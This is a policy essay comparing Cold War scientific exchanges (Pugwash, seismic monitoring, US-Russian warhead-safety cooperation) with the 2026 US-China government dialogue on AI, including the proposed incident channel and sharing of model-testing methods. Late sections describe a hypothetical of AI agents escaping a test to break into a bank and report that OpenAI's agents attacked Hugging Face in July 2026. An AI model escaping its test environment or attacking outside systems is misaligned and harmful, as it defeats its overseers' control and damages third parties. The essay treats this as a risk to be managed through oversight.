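The Party's Central Committee approved all four members of the first Soviet delegation. Three were scientists, and the fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially a translator but also watched the meeting for the KGB. The delegation's leader, the chemist Alexander Topchiev, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had belonged to the Party since 1932.

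Lüscher found the delegations' instructions in the Academy's archives. Those for the second conference, in 1958, ran to 12 pages and told the scientists to press for an end to nuclear tests. At the third, they were to condemn the American intervention in Lebanon. When they got home, they wrote reports assuring the leadership that they had kept to the Party's position. The Party also used the conferences for propaganda, ordering newspapers to cover them extensively.

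But the scientists had some room to act on their own. In 1960 Topchiev formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the idea because it would have discredited Pugwash in the West, and the organisers declined. Afterwards Topchiev took Rotblat aside and thanked him for it.

Topchiev could also get a proposal to the country's leaders. In 1958 Szilard suggested that 10 to 15 American and Soviet scientists meet privately to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme. The Party leadership approved it that June, although the first meeting didn't take place until 1960.

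### Western participants and their governments

American participants travelled as private citizens, but some also advised the White House. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, attended the 1958 conference and reported to President Eisenhower and his science advisers. In 1960 he went to a conference in Moscow and told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with the next president on a test ban. A few weeks later he became President Kennedy's science adviser. He wrote in 1987 that his Soviet contacts had been "very important to me in my effort to achieve a nuclear test-ban".

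Other officials were less impressed. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Rabinowitch in 1960 that he wasn't sure the conferences had any value. The next year, Senator Thomas Dodd published a report that portrayed the American participants as Soviet dupes. Rubinson (2020), in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, finds that the report did little immediate harm, but that such accusations encouraged President Johnson to cut the government's links with Pugwash. Some on the European left suspected instead that the American group was working for the CIA.

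An official role could also limit a scientist's unofficial contacts. *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a discussion of Pugwash's history (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), mentions a State Department rule from the early 1960s that forbade members of an arms control agency's advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

### The sealed seismic stations

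The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban since 1958. Underground tests were the main obstacle, because a small one shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1960 the Soviet government offered three inspections a year, and the Americans suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer and, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, said that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

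Three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way around this at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962. Each country would accept unmanned seismic stations in its earthquake zones. The instruments would be sealed so that the host could not secretly alter the records, and outsiders would collect the data. With better nearby records, seismologists could identify more tremors as earthquakes, so fewer tremors would need an inspection. Newspapers called the stations "black boxes".

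By December the Soviet government had officially proposed three of these stations on its own territory. A British minister told Parliament that the stations could help with detection but could not replace all inspections (Hansard, 1962). American officials largely agreed. In early 1963 the Soviet government again accepted three inspections a year, while the Americans reduced their demand to seven. That March, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that neither side would go further. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so the stations were not needed.

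The proposal became Soviet policy within about three months, so the government was paying attention to what its scientists discussed in London. It may have approved the idea beforehand and used the scientists to test the Western reaction. The black boxes narrowed the dispute over underground tests but did not settle it.

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives the scientists a larger role, using Russian archives and interviews to argue that contact with Western colleagues strengthened Soviet supporters of arms control. Khrushchev faced opposition to a test ban at home and abroad, and the scientists gave him technical arguments and evidence that some influential Americans wanted an agreement.

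Sceptics can point to reasons for the test ban that had little to do with Pugwash. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders, and a ban that left out underground tests needed no inspectors. American instruments were also improving. In 1962 Time reported that the United States had detected a French underground test in the Sahara from more than 5,000 miles away and was already reconsidering its demand for internationally staffed stations in the Soviet Union. However, Wiesner, who had been to two Pugwash conferences, reportedly favoured giving up stations on Soviet soil altogether, so it is hard to separate the government's own reasons from the influence of scientists who had met their Soviet counterparts.

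### The argument about missile defence

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Many Soviet scientists saw nothing wrong with this, because they thought such a system could only save lives. Their American colleagues argued that it made war more likely. If one country defended its cities, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences. In a crisis, the defended country might also be tempted to strike first, hoping that its defences could stop the few missiles that survived.

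Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, made this case at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964 and got a cool reception. The Americans kept trying at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American group that had grown out of Szilard's proposal. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each site.

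Evangelista and colleagues confirm that the Soviet participants did not accept the argument at first and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. It is harder to prove that the Soviet scientists then persuaded their government. One of the documents Evangelista found most useful was a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov was asking the Academy to keep supporting the group, so he had good reason to exaggerate its influence. In a 1994 interview summarised in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Evangelista said that the Soviet archives contained less than one might hope.

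The Soviet government also had practical reasons to sign. The Moscow system was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. In September 1967 the United States announced its own missile defence system, and Soviet planners could reasonably fear that it would be better than theirs. Soviet leaders had heard the argument from the American government as well as from scientists. That June, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it.

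Fear of the American system probably best explains why Soviet leaders agreed to negotiate, but it doesn't fully explain why they agreed to leave most of their own cities undefended. For that, they had to believe that a race to build defences would be more dangerous than having almost none, and they may have found this easier to believe when Soviet scientists said it.

Historians have not settled how much the Pugwash conferences influenced policy. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call this a "thorny question". Supporters of President Reagan often credit his hard line with ending the Cold War. Abrams (2001) dismissed that view as conservative mythology in a review of Evangelista's book, but he had helped to found the physicians' movement that the book studies alongside Pugwash.

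### A private agreement to monitor test sites

In 1986 an American environmental organisation secured Soviet agreement to seismic monitoring near a nuclear test site, which years of official talks had not produced. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped nuclear tests the previous August and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it said it could not verify a ban.

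That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, that a foreign group could install seismometers around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), who was already promoting a similar project, later described the offer as an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy.

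On May 28, 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the aim was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. Seismologists from American universities had the first Soviet station running on July 9, six weeks after the signing. The stations in Nevada were to be on land the US government didn't own.

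Only the American side was private. The Soviet government directed the Academy, and the Party leadership approved the project, put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team and ordered publicity on television and in *Pravda*. In the Los Angeles Times article *UC San Diego Seismologists*, one of the American seismologists said he strongly suspected that the Soviets had motives beyond science, but he still thought the experiments were worth doing.

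The Soviet government also controlled what the Americans could record. When it resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. That September, the two teams instead set off three large chemical explosions to measure how well the stations could detect a blast.

The project made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never let foreigners monitor its test sites. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. In 1988 the weapons laboratories took official measurements at each other's test sites. The project did not bring about a test ban, however, and the United States went on testing until 1992.

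The NRDC could make this agreement because it didn't need its own government to support a test ban. If the American seismologists had been federal employees, the administration could have told them to stay at home. This disadvantage of state control is easy to miss in the Soviet example, because the Soviet leaders wanted the contact in 1986.

### Access at home and credibility abroad

The scientists who made a difference could get a hearing from their own leaders and were believed by the other side. Wiesner, Topchiev and Velikhov had both advantages, while others had only one. Eaton was on friendly terms with Khrushchev, but a Soviet translator recalled that the leadership never took seriously his offers to mediate. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was admired abroad but lost his influence at home after becoming a dissident. He wrote to Pugwash in 1975 and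 1982 to criticise Soviet science diplomacy. According to the paper *Two Letters to the Pugwash* (2026), the second letter never reached the meeting he had written it for.

The scientists also needed their governments to let them travel and to let those who knew secrets discuss general questions. Most of all, they needed a leader who was interested in what they had heard, and they could lose that when the leader changed, as they did under Johnson. They did not need permission to share weapon designs, since Millionshchikov, for example, could discuss whether missile defences were dangerous without explaining how a Soviet interceptor worked.

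AI researchers would find that separation harder to maintain. To explain why a safeguard fails, a scientist may have to reveal training methods that her company keeps secret from its American competitors as well as from China. The physicists at Pugwash had no commercial reason for secrecy. State ownership could remove that reason for AI researchers, but the government might then classify the same information.

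Cold War scientists also had more time. Eight years passed between the Pugwash conference in India and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the weapons under discussion changed slowly enough for the argument to stay relevant. AI developers may replace a model within months, so scientists who meet once a year could end up discussing systems that nobody uses any more.

AI also has no equivalent of seismology. Shock waves from an underground explosion cross borders, and American and Soviet seismologists could interpret the same recordings using the same physics. They sometimes disagreed about the size of an explosion, but they knew what they were measuring and how to measure it better. Scientists have no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A model's test score can depend on the questions and software the testers choose, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they tested each other's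 models. American and Chinese scientists could study the same results and disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed a red line.

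## Exchanges between American, Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories

Nuclear weapons designers from the United States and the Soviet Union first worked together in 1988, when each country let a team from the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American weapons laboratories cooperated with Russian ones for two decades and, more briefly, with Chinese ones. Unlike the scientists at Pugwash, the participants officially represented their laboratories and had instructions about what they could discuss. The laboratories cooperated despite state ownership, but each programme needed political approval to begin and ended mainly because of political decisions.

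### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had still not approved it in the mid-1980s, because the two governments disagreed about how to check each other's tests. They had accused each other of cheating about 160 times, according to Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among Los Alamos staff who took part in these events.

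The Soviet Union wanted to estimate the size of explosions from seismic waves. The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and record how fast the shock wave travels along it. The administration considered CORRTEX more accurate, but it was more intrusive. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the cable had to be within 10 or 15 yards of the blast. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to settle the dispute by experiment.

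Their Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two explosions, one in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Scientists from both countries measured each explosion. They had worried that they might calculate different yields from the same readings, because the calculation also depends on how shock waves move through the local rock. They compared their rock measurements beforehand and found close agreement, and their yields for both explosions also matched well. On the day of the second test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Negotiators finished the verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that year.

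The cable could also pick up electromagnetic signals from the exploding device, which might reveal how the device worked. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, recalls that the Soviet side struggled even to explain this worry without giving away secrets. The engineers filtered out the high-frequency part of the signal, which wasn't needed to measure the yield. Avrorin tells the story in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), a chapter of *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume history by people who took part in the exchanges.

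Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. He later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, and his support was essential to the laboratory exchanges that followed.

### From a letter to a contract

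Soviet scientists were keener than their American colleagues to continue. In 1989 Alexander Pavlovskii wrote to a Los Alamos physicist to suggest joint experiments with very strong magnetic fields. Pavlovskii worked at Arzamas-16, the secret city where Soviet physicists had designed their first atomic bomb. Los Alamos had no way to reply to his offer. In December 1990 the laboratory sent a plan for cooperation to the National Security Council, but heard nothing for about nine months.

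The US government became interested in laboratory exchanges as the Soviet Union was falling apart. In December 1991 the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his laboratory directors how to stop Soviet weapons scientists from taking their skills to countries such as Iran or Iraq. Siegfried Hecker, who then ran Los Alamos and later edited *Doomed to Cooperate*, suggested asking the directors of the Soviet laboratories. In February 1992 the directors of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and their American counterparts went to Russia later that month.

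At Chelyabinsk-70, the scientists drafted a list of joint projects and signed it on condition that the US government approved. Watkins immediately approved the basic science. The other subjects, including the control of nuclear material and even environmental research, needed review by several government departments.

In October 1992 Los Alamos and Arzamas-16 signed their first contracts. Los Alamos paid $100,000 to test a large Russian generator and another $100,000 for five devices that produce strong magnetic fields. It used its discretionary research budget and paid only when the Russians delivered the work, so that critics could not say it had handed over money for an unknown purpose. Steve Younger, who managed the work for Los Alamos, had crossed out large parts of an earlier Russian list of topics because they were sensitive or classified.

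Money mattered a great deal to the Russian scientists, whose salaries often arrived late. But Pavlovskii insisted that they did not want welfare, and they hoped that working with Los Alamos would raise their standing with their own government. They initially refused to join a multinational research centre that the West was setting up for former weapons scientists. They trusted their old rivals more than a wider group of countries on sensitive subjects.

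### Contracts to protect nuclear material

Arzamas-16 had double fences and armed guards, but these were designed to stop outsiders. Nobody used its extensive paper records to check how much plutonium it held, so a worker could have stolen some without anyone noticing. Talks between governments made little progress on this problem. Russian officials would not admit a weakness, and the Pentagon wanted to spend its aid money in the United States.

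In April 1994 Charles Curtis, a senior official at the Energy Department, agreed to find $2 million for a direct approach. Congress had just criticised the government over reported thefts of nuclear material. Younger telephoned Radi Ilkaev at Arzamas-16, who got permission from Moscow over a weekend. In June the two laboratories signed six contracts for a computerised system that would track nuclear material and raise an alarm after any unauthorised change. The Russian director admitted only during the June visit, more than two years after Hecker had first asked, that stopping a thief on his own staff was "a problem". A demonstration built with American and Russian equipment was running by January 1995.

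The two laboratories could move quickly because their staff had already worked together on physics experiments. The American side could also pay Russian engineers and buy Russian equipment, which the Pentagon's programme had not allowed. The Energy Department later took over the government programme and ran it the same way. In 1996 the direct laboratory programme received $5 million of the $45 million for this work, so most of the later spending went through government agreements.

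By 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on security at nuclear material sites in Russia and other countries, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). The total, including the Pentagon's share and the protection of warheads, was over $2.2 billion. The department reported that it had "secured" 175 buildings, but GAO noted that this count included some with only limited improvements. Russia had also refused access to two sites with vast amounts of material. An earlier GAO report, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), found that work was under way to protect 192 tonnes of material, but that Russian secrecy was holding up work on several hundred tonnes more.

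Hecker (2023) notes in *Epilogue* that none of the disasters the West had feared in the Russian nuclear complex happened. It is harder to say how much credit the programme deserves. Better locks and records presumably made theft more difficult, but Hecker said in 1996 that he had always thought the danger of losing scientists to Iraq or Iran was quite small, because the scientists were patriots.

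### Discussing warheads without revealing designs

In December 1992 Russian specialists visiting Los Alamos asked for a meeting about dismantling warheads. The Americans thought their government had to approve such a discussion. While they waited, the State and Energy departments let them hold seminars on less sensitive subjects, such as containers that could survive an accident. By September 1993 the laboratories had 40 small projects under way, worth $500,000 in all.

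The American and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement in December 1994. On the Russian side, the atomic energy ministry wrote the detailed terms under the general direction of the foreign ministry. Olga Vorontsova of Arzamas-16 describes three kinds of information. Specialists could never exchange the most secret kind. They could discuss the second kind, which included weaknesses that neither country wanted terrorists to know about, only with each other's laboratories. They could share the rest with anyone.

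Much of the work dealt with equipment and procedures for handling warheads rather than with warhead design. Engineers discussed storage containers, railway cars, lightning protection, and accident response. Even a container raised sensitive questions, because its designers had to know the size and heat of the plutonium parts it would hold.

The exchanges sometimes got closer to the weapon itself. At a workshop in Russia in 2000, Livermore staff explained how a solvent could dissolve explosives stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russian specialists called this "a gift". They could use the chemistry without learning how the American warhead worked. When the veteran Russian designer Arkady Brish lectured in the United States, his minister told him to explain the broad approach and leave out the details.

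A separate protocol, signed in Moscow in 1996, covered science that would help both countries keep their weapons safe without nuclear tests. According to a presentation published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), exchanges had to cover only unclassified subjects, avoid direct applications to warheads, and benefit both countries. Lev Ryabev, the Russian deputy minister who negotiated the protocol, thought mutual benefit was crucial because a one-sided exchange would cause suspicion.

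The Russians believed the United States had promised them fast computers, but American export rules prevented delivery, which caused resentment for years. Some subjects also remained off limits. Officials refused to let the laboratories model dismantlement together on computers, and Rodion Voznyuk of Chelyabinsk-70 said it was hard to discuss such subjects only in general terms.

Hecker maintains that neither side gave away national security information. Outsiders can't check this, and his account, like most of the others, comes from someone who is proud of the programme. But both governments kept renewing or widening the work through the 1990s, which suggests that their security services had not found a serious leak.

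### How the Russian programme ended

The warhead agreement was renewed in 2000 with a deliberately vague clause on dismantlement. More American laboratories joined, and the work expanded into arms control and ways to verify that a country had destroyed its warheads. Several participants from both countries think the expansion was a mistake because it took the laboratories away from safety and closer to secrets. Roger Hagengruber, who had started the work at Sandia, also blames companies and former officials who exploited it for profit. He thinks this "nuclear tourism" made Russia's security service less tolerant.

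The agreement expired in 2005. Americans often attribute this to tighter Russian security, while some Russians blame Washington for raising new questions about liability. In 2006 the United States proposed additional documents on liability and intellectual property, but the two sides never completed the legal basis for new contracts. Vorontsova thinks the programme had by then achieved its original aims and shown that the two sides could cooperate on sensitive subjects "in the absence of political friendship".

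Work on securing nuclear material continued under other agreements, though GAO questioned in 2010 whether Russian leaders were still committed to it. Russia had become richer and less willing to be treated as a recipient of aid. After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists. The US government was still willing to cooperate on security but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy projects. The Russian government wanted those projects but no longer wanted help with security at its own sites.

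The cooperation ended before the Energy Department had finished all its planned work, and American officials could no longer observe the Russian sites. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reports that the United States had helped improve security at dozens of sites, but that little was known about their security since then, including whether Russia had maintained the equipment.

### China and the Cox Report

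American and Chinese nuclear scientists had occasional contact from the late 1970s. In the mid-1990s the American weapons laboratories began a more formal exchange with Chinese institutes, including the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. This exchange was much smaller than the one with Russia and covered the protection of nuclear material, export controls and ways to verify a test ban. In July 1998 the two sides demonstrated equipment for protecting and tracking nuclear material at a civilian institute near Beijing.

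In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a declassified report accusing China of stealing secret information about American warheads, including the W88, the most modern. It also claimed that Chinese scientists had used their contacts with American laboratories to solve problems in weapons physics. China denied the accusations. The exchange stopped, and later that year Congress tightened the rules on foreign visitors to the laboratories.

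The Cox Report made the case against the exchange seem stronger than it was. Investigators thought China had obtained the W88 information between 1984 and 1992, before the formal programme began. In an assessment published that April, American intelligence agencies concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons development, but could not separate its contribution from those of scientific contacts, published material and China's own research. Scholars at Stanford later criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions. The committee still had some reason to worry about contacts, because a visitor can learn something useful from an unclassified conversation.

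Relations were already bad that month because American bombs had hit China's embassy in Belgrade and China had suspended arms control talks. Cooperation on nuclear security later resumed through official agreements, and the two governments opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016.

### Using these methods for AI

State-owned AI laboratories could use the same three categories of information. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory might want to warn each other privately about a jailbreak that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Private companies can already share some of this information within export controls. Classified laboratories would need a formal agreement like the one signed in 1994.

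The cable filter would be harder to copy in AI testing. Physicists could discard the part of the signal that might reveal the bomb's design, but AI testers need a model's answers to judge its safeguards, and a rival could use those answers to distill the model.

The United States could help Russia guard its plutonium because the Americans had plenty of their own and didn't want to steal Russia's. But an American or Chinese AI laboratory might want to steal the other's model, and a detailed account of how that model was protected would make the theft easier. The two laboratories could still discuss general practices, such as how to detect an employee copying files.

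Hecker and his colleagues could act within weeks in 1992 because scientists on both sides had spent years getting to know each other and proposing experiments. Staff at state-owned AI laboratories could prepare in the same way, if their governments let them meet. They would still need both governments' permission to begin joint work and to continue it. The American and Russian governments stopped their laboratories' meetings even though, by 2014, the laboratories had long experience of working together and new agreements ready to use.

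## The US–China government dialogue on AI

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI, which diplomats call "Track 1" talks, on and off since May 2024. By early December 2026 these talks had produced a promise about nuclear weapons, a plan for regular discussions and an agreement to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Nothing public shows that the two governments had yet exchanged the kind of technical safety information that American labs give each other.

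### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and a department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady its relations with the United States, as climate talks had once done, while the Americans wanted a specialised discussion of AI risks.

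Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Talks open window for cooperation* that both sides called the meeting "constructive". But the two governments issued no joint statement. In their separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Asia Society, writing before the 2026 dialogue began, called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was probably an easy promise to make, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. The promise gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

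The Geneva channel lapsed when the Trump administration took office in January 2025, as did the State Department post held by one of the officials who had led it. Asia Society blames the channel's lapse mainly on how it was staffed.

### The agreements of May and September 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House had already published a fact sheet on the visit, but the detailed summary in Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* covers trade, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. At that stage, the evidence for the agreement seems to have come only from China.

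On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The next day Bessent announced a formal dialogue and an "incident line". Xi later visited Washington on a state visit, and both governments then put the agreement in writing.

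*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which closely match. The countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November or earlier, and set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text kept "AI", and the foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline*). The difference is minor, but it shows that one government's account of what the presidents agreed to may go further than the other's.

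The dialogue and the channel are still the best-documented results of the official talks, but they are based on two parallel announcements. Neither government has published a signed agreement or a date for opening the channel.

### What the incident channel is for

Suppose an American lab's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agents. The danger is real, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

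Bessent wants the channel to cover more than accidents. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he said the governments should agree on protocols for the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Qazinform also lists biological weapons. Both countries could be victims of such attacks, so each has a reason to warn the other.

Most of the working details are not public. The White House did not define an incident, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. As of mid-November, nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,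 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments have also not published a deadline for sending a warning or a role for companies.

The companies' role matters because a lab will often know about an accident before its government does, and may find out late. OpenAI says it discovered on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the July 11–13 attack on Hugging Face. Until then, American officials could not have learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible, and a better channel to Beijing would not have changed that. Bessent called the attack "the responsibility of the OpenAI management", but the published plans for the channel don't require a lab to report anything to the officials who would run it.

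State control could shorten this delay, since a state-owned lab could report directly to the officials in charge of the channel. But officials might be more reluctant to send the alert, because they could no longer blame the accident on a private company.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for technical information about malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups and unintended effects across borders. Officials would use it for routine exchanges so that it would still work in an emergency. They would use other channels for attacks clearly attributed to a state. This limit is sensible, but in the first hours of an incident nobody may know whether a state was behind it.

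Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take as a model the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong.

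China-US Focus calls the value of an AI hotline "questionable" because the record of earlier crisis channels is discouraging. In February 2023, for example, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments may have recognised the problem, because in September 2026 they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

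### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. The Chinese government's written account promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which noted that the United States had not yet published its own.

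The following day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke that day of "joint guardrails" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*), which is at least consistent with Bessent's account. According to the Chinese version, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is broader and doesn't mention military decisions.

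Bessent also described the understanding in two different ways. He first referred to "any military decisions" but then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but probably not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments would still have to decide which actions are major and how much human involvement is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such a loose remark by a finance minister on television is very unlikely to bind the United States under international law.

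It is also unclear how much of the September agreement the two governments have carried out. Bessent had said officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI dangers and how to communicate about incidents, but press accounts of the summit describe the presidents' talks and mention no separate working session. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was open.

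Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. Stan notes that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any result in Miami would probably involve only the United States and China.

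### Exchanging methods for testing models

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest he came to proposing the kind of exchange that labs have with each other, but he did not propose that either country test the other's models or share its results.

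Comparing testing methods could still be useful, because American and Chinese officials who disagreed about how dangerous a model is would first need to know how each side had tested it.

But a government might hold back its best tests. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires detailed knowledge of how to make one, and anyone who reads the questions can see what the testers know. The two governments could more safely begin with procedures, such as how to keep an AI agent off the internet during a test. Bessent said only what he expected to happen, and there is no public evidence that Chinese officials have agreed to a programme or received any American testing methods.

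### Competition and Trump's view of regulation

Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. But at the White House, Xi called for AI development to stay "always under human control" (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Guo had said in May that the two countries should promote AI and improve its governance.

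The American government objects to global governance of AI. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But after Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He could hold both positions if each country wrote its own rules and the two exchanged information about them. His opposition to global regulation would rule out an international body with power over developers.

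Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign ministry called the move a typical case of economic coercion, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Bessent maintained the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview he said any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although in September he had blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face. If American officials see Chinese models as the main threat, they will be reluctant to tell China about weaknesses in American models.

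Bessent and He also handle the trade talks, whereas security officials and diplomats led the Geneva meeting. Sharing negotiators with the trade talks probably helps the AI talks get the presidents' attention, but it could also expose them to the next trade dispute. The current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. China has suspended talks over an unrelated dispute before. In August 2022 it suspended military and climate discussions because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan.

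### Compared with what the labs share

The governments and the labs worry about many of the same dangers, but the labs have gone further in exchanging technical material.

| Subject | Among the American labs | Between the two governments |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and security flaws | Frontier Model Forum members exchange them | No exchange announced |
| Attackers and misuse | The Forum's agreement covers details of threats | Bessent wants protocols on non-state groups |
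| Dangerous capabilities | The Forum's agreement covers them | Bessent has named runaway agents and biological weapons |
| Tests of each other's models | OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 | None announced |
| Testing methods | Labs have published some of theirs | Bessent expects an exchange |
| Urgent incidents | Nvidia's alliance has proposed a wider exchange | Both governments have agreed on a channel |
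| Copying of models | Three labs share information about Chinese distillation | No exchange announced |
| Military decisions | Outside the Forum's agreement | Bessent reports an understanding |

If one lab sends another a working jailbreak, engineers can try it on their own model and fix the flaw. A government alert that a serious incident has occurred may prevent retaliation, but it won't help engineers unless it includes technical details. The channel's published description contains no commitment to share such details.

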